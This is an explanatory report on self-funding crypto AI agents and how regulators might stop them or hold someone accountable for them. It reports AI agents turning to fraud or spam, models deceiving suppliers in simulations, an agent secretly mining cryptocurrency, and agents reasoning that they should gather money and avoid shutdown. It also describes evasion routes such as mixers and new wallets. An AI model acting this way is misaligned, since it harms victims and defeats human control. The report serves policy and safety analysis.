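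Hu and Fangting's prediction requires changes that happen to keep the agent profitable. Most unplanned changes to a working program probably make it worse, so a single unattended agent seems more likely to stop than to drift into a new way of earning. The prediction is more plausible for a large population. If thousands of agents lost their owners, a few might change in profitable ways, and those would still be running years later.

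A solvent agent could still lose its host, its platform account, its model or its key, or suffer a software fault. If each of these five risks independently has a 10 per cent chance per year of stopping the agent for good, the agent has a 59 per cent chance of lasting one year, 7 per cent of lasting five and about 0.5 per cent of lasting ten. If each risk were only 1 per cent a year, its chance of lasting ten years would be about 60 per cent.

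The agent could reduce some of these risks without human help by keeping a spare server, using two model suppliers and selling on more than one platform. Protecting the key and the software is harder, because a backup key gives thieves another copy to steal and a backup of the software contains the same faults as the original.

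## What could go wrong, and who would answer for it?

An agent that can't cover its costs honestly will stop running unless it finds other money, and fraud or spam may pay better than honest work. Qu and colleagues consider this the main security risk of self-funding agents. An agent that keeps adjusting its methods to raise revenue may find an illegal one its developer never intended, then keep improving it. Defenders can learn to recognise traditional malware because its behaviour is usually fixed, but an agent can change its approach whenever a filter blocks it.

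Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion in *On the Loose* (2026), an essay on his site Hyperdimensional. He expects agents to compete for online gig work until it pays only a "subsistence" income. Crime sometimes pays much more. He suggests, for example, that an agent could search existing data for people's affairs and other secrets. But he is very unsure how much crime to expect, because that depends on the laws and institutions people build.

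Agents that are nearly broke have the strongest incentive to misbehave. Suppose honest work earns an agent $31 a month after costs and spam would earn it $200, but each month of spamming carries a 20 per cent chance that someone seizes all its money. Spam brings in an extra $169 a month. An agent with $5,000 would lose an average of $1,000 a month to seizures, so honest work would be more profitable. An agent with $100 would lose an average of only $20. In this example, spam is more profitable for any agent with less than $845, ignoring the future income it would lose if caught.

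Fraud can also become more common without any agent changing its behaviour. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents commit fraud, and that after a year 60 per cent of them are still solvent, compared with 10 per cent of the honest ones. That leaves 30 fraudulent agents and 95 honest ones, so the fraudulent share has risen from 5 to 24 per cent.

The closest real case comes from Alibaba. Marino and Juels report that researchers there found an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Because that agent had no bills to pay, the case shows that an agent may look for money unprompted, but not that having to pay for hosting makes this more likely.

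### Would the model refuse?

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Qu and colleagues expect this training to help, because a model that has learned legal and ethical limits may reject a fraudulent plan even when it pays better. They think the training would reduce the risk but not remove it, since an agent that runs for years will face situations its training didn't cover.

Small failure rates add up when an agent runs for a long time. Suppose an agent considers one fraudulent scheme a day and its model refuses 99.9 per cent of the time. If the refusals are independent, the agent has a 31 per cent chance of committing fraud at least once in a year. With a 99 per cent refusal rate, the chance is 97 per cent. Real refusals aren't independent, because a model that rejects a scheme one day will probably reject it the next, so the true risk could be much lower.

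Training also does not seem to prevent smaller offences. Models deceived suppliers in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations, although the models might have behaved better if they had been sure that the suppliers were real.

A model may also fail to refuse a harmful request because it looks ordinary, as when an agent running a fake shop asks for 500 product descriptions. If one model does refuse, the agent may be able to buy answers from another. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, note that a few hours of extra training can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Careful training by the leading companies therefore protects the public only from agents that use those companies' models.

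### Losses to token buyers

Some people buy an agent's token because they think a machine won't cheat them. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents, most of them developers and founders, and analysed ten recorded talks. They found that trust was the main reason for building these systems. One developer said people trust agents in crypto markets because "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped", meaning that nobody will sell a large holding at once and make the price collapse.

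An enclave can stop the developer from selling the agent's tokens, but the agent still has to sell some to pay its bills. In the earlier liquidity-pool example, the agent's sale cut the paper value of other people's 800 million tokens from $400,000 to $100,000 without anyone having to lie or steal.

Another interviewee said that experienced crypto users treat the money they put into an agent as a "game token" and don't mind losing it. That may be true of some buyers, but most of the interviewees build or finance these systems, so their statements are weak evidence of what the buyers thought.

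A buyer who suspects fraud needs a person or company to sue, proof of what that person or company did, and money that a court can reach. Marino and Juels give a hypothetical example in which a person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract's blockchain address may not identify anyone. In most cases nobody can delete the contract, so it may go on taking money from new victims after the agent has stopped. If an enclave holds the only key to the agent's wallet, a court that orders repayment can't make the transfer itself.

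Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency gives AI agents three new ways to cause harm. They call these autonomy, because nobody can easily stop or reverse the payments; anonymity, because the payments carry no names; and automaticity, because a smart contract can pay strangers for a job without either side having to trust the other. An agent could use such a contract to hire criminals. (Qu and colleagues add that websites already let agents hire people for physical tasks.)

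Marino and Juels also consider objections to their view. Blockchain records are public, which often helps investigators, and exchanges may know who their customers are. Critics could also say that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes, only committed by agents. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale and may cause harm that nobody intended.

### Why build an agent that nobody can stop?

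Sigil Wen wanted to free agents from needing human permission, and Marvin Tong wanted to free them from the limits of human designers. The people Hu and colleagues interviewed talked more about the failings of human administrators, who can steal money, take bribes or change the rules. An agent with public accounts and a key that no human holds seems to solve these problems. It can also run without breaks or staff turnover. As one interviewee said, "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy."

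Removing the need to trust an administrator is a reasonable aim for a shared fund whose members don't trust one another. But the members must then trust a language model, and language models make mistakes and can be manipulated by strangers. Hu and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a kill switch gives someone the control that the design was meant to remove, but without one, nobody can stop an agent that goes wrong.

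Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants people to keep control of AI. In a talk at the Agentic Ethereum 2025 summit, which Hu and colleagues analysed, he described "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". He saw uses for AI in decentralised systems, such as moderating discussions and helping to distribute public funds, but his principle is hard to reconcile with an agent that no one can direct after its launch.

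Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), researchers connected with an academic group called the Initiative for Cryptocurrencies and Contracts, warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* of "unstoppable autonomous agents" that cannot be shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary commercial agent might escape and copy itself. They say an agent with almost any goal has a reason to gather money and avoid being switched off, because it needs to keep running to reach that goal. They think current models cannot yet fully replicate themselves onto outside servers, and they leave open how anyone could shut down an agent when no single party has the authority or ability to do so.

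Ball considers self-funding agents inevitable. He has met people, some of them wealthy, who told him they intend to release swarms of these agents. He still opposes a complete ban, because it would shut law-abiding agents out of legal work and push them towards crime. He compares this to how the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse.

The comparison assumes that agents would survive a ban. Few agents have been shown to cover their costs even with legal access to customers and servers, so a ban might bankrupt most of them. Ball's argument is stronger for agents that are already good at crime, since they would lose the least.

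### How responsibility spreads

Several parties contribute to what a self-funding agent does, and each can plausibly blame the others. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) argue that responsibility spreads across designers, infrastructure providers, the people who govern blockchain protocols, and participants in the agent's economy. They attribute this to "infrastructural sovereignty", in which an agent has independence similar to a state's, but only because its hardware and networks are hard to interfere with, not because other institutions recognise its authority. This independence is a matter of degree, and a weak point in the infrastructure reduces it.

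Hu and Fangting go further and claim that none of the parties can see inside the enclave or stop the agent. This claim is too strong for most agents, as the table shows.

| Party | Power over the agent | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | None, if it kept no keys or kill switch | The original program and goal |
| Host | Can switch off the machine | Nothing inside an enclave |
| Model company | Can refuse its requests | The text of each request |
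| Stablecoin issuer | Can freeze its stablecoins | Payments, but not always their purpose |
| Token holders | Can sell its token | Public posts and payments |

Several of these parties can stop the agent or make it harder to run, but none of them sees everything it does. A host might rent a machine to a fraudster without knowing it, and a victim of the fraud may not know which host to contact.

Claims that agents are unstoppable can also be exaggerated. *Sovereign Agents* says that even the people who deployed Spore.fun's agents could not terminate them on their own, despite the project's kill switch. A developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* said that the switch stopped an agent's server if the agent's token fell in value for two weeks. Another interviewee said that most agents collapse when someone cuts off their data or access to outside services.

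The gap in responsibility is smaller today than the theory suggests, because Phala, Conway Research and Truth Terminal's foundation are all organisations that a victim could find. It would be much harder to find anyone responsible for an agent whose developer was anonymous and whose copies ran on several hosts.

Hu and colleagues give four reasons why the law may fail in such a case. No single country's law covers a worldwide network, the technology resists outside control, punishing the person who launched an agent may not stop it, and the agent itself isn't a legal person that anyone can sue. The first two apply to many internet crimes, but the last two matter more here because a self-funding agent can keep paying its host while its developer is in prison.

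### Cutting off the money

Ball calls the cost of computing the only limit on copying that is built into AI itself. Anyone who can block the agent's money can therefore make it stop running sooner, without finding its developer or getting into its enclave.

The quickest way to stop the agent is to freeze its stablecoins. Allen and colleagues report that Circle and Tether, two of the main issuers, can and do freeze tokens when sanctions require it. A freeze works even if the agent's key is inside an enclave, because the issuer's smart contract blocks the transfer. But the agent can avoid a freeze by exchanging its stablecoins for a token without such controls, or by using a mixer, a service that combines many people's payments to hide where the money came from. Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite issuers' power to freeze them.

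A freeze also doesn't affect money the agent has already spent. If the posting agent described earlier had bought $200 of credit from its host, it could run for almost three months after the freeze. An issuer could also freeze the wrong wallet and bankrupt an honest agent, which has no bank manager or lawyer to help it.

Governments can also impose duties on exchanges, which often have to check their customers' identities before changing cryptocurrency into ordinary money. These checks work against a human thief who wants dollars, but an agent may never need dollars because it can pay for its server and model in stablecoins. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, has regulated exchanges as money transmitters since 2013, but not people who simply use cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues note that an agent paying others directly from its own wallet would avoid the points where these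 rules mainly apply.

A self-funding agent has to pay a host to keep running, so duties on hosts would probably reach more agents than duties on exchanges. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, which a host could do without reading the contents of an enclave. A regulator could also require hosts to verify who is renting, but this would exclude honest ownerless agents too, and dishonest ones could move to hosts in countries without the rule. Qu and colleagues conclude that central controls can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't eliminate them.

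Ball instead proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier. The identifier would link an agent working for a person to that person, and give an ownerless agent its own identity. Companies could then refuse to deal with an agent that had committed crimes, and authorities could freeze its assets. The agent would have a reason to behave well, since it would otherwise lose access to the legal economy.

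A banned agent is hard to keep out because it can instantly create a new wallet and return under a new name. Ball considers tying identifiers to the underlying model, so that enough crimes by copies of one model would get all its ownerless agents banned. That ban would be harder to escape, but it would punish agents that had done nothing wrong. Allen and colleagues point out that a record of past behaviour also can't protect an agent's first victim. They suggest adding spending limits and automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when its payments suddenly change.

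### Compensating the victims

Freezing an agent's money may stop the harm, but it doesn't guarantee that the victims get anything back. Requiring a bond, a deposit that the agent loses if it causes harm, could set money aside for them. In the spam example, the bond would have to be at least $845 to make spamming unprofitable for an agent with nothing else to lose. But an honest agent making $31 a month would need more than two years to save that much. A bond large enough to deter fraud could therefore keep out the small, honest agents that have the best chance of supporting themselves.

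Insurance spreads the cost. If one agent in 100 causes $50,000 of damage each year, the average cost is $500 per agent, or about $42 a month. That is still more than the honest agent's profit, even before the insurer's own expenses. A careful agent could pay less only if the insurer could tell that it was careful, which an enclave makes difficult. An attestation wouldn't help much, because it doesn't show how a language model will behave.

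Somebody also has to take out the insurance policy and answer claims. *Trustless Autonomy* suggests that this may require new legal constructions, and there are several proposals. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes ETHOS, which would combine a worldwide register of agents with special legal entities that must carry insurance. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses the "A-corp", a legal entity that groups all of one user's agents so that someone remains accountable even when the agents copy themselves or vanish. The A-corp acts on behalf of a user, so it doesn't fit an agent without one.

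Qu and colleagues consider giving the agent itself a limited legal personality, like a company's. Courts could then fine it, order it to stop, or require it to carry insurance, without granting it human rights. But its makers could use this status to avoid liability themselves. They could launch an agent with little money, collect its profits, and leave victims to sue an agent that has nothing, or only tokens that hardly anyone will buy.

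For this reason, Qu and colleagues would also keep people liable if they materially help launch an agent or benefit from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. This would work best when the developer takes a share of the agent's income, because the payments show who profits. It would be far less effective when each offspring agent keeps its own money and the developer is anonymous.

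The recent legal developments that come closest all look for a responsible person or organisation:

- In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability case to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide, as Qu and colleagues report.
- In January 2026, Singapore published guidance on AI agents. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, it holds that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.
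- Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands have brought cases against Roman Storm and Alexey Pertsev, developers of the mixer Tornado Cash. Allen and colleagues explain that the argument depends on the work of keeping the service running, rather than on having written its code.

None of these concerned a self-funding agent, but the Tornado Cash argument could apply to one. A person who repairs an agent, renews its server or replaces its launch method might count as its operator. A developer quoted in *Trustless Autonomy* accepted legal responsibility for an agent whose token a stranger had issued: "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does".

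Basing liability on control could encourage developers to give up control of their agents. A developer who keeps a kill switch and fixes faults would be liable, while one who destroys the keys and abandons the agent might not be. Qu and colleagues' proposal avoids this by treating the lack of required safeguards as a reason for liability. The proposal would still do little to deter someone who launches an agent anonymously and never takes money from it.
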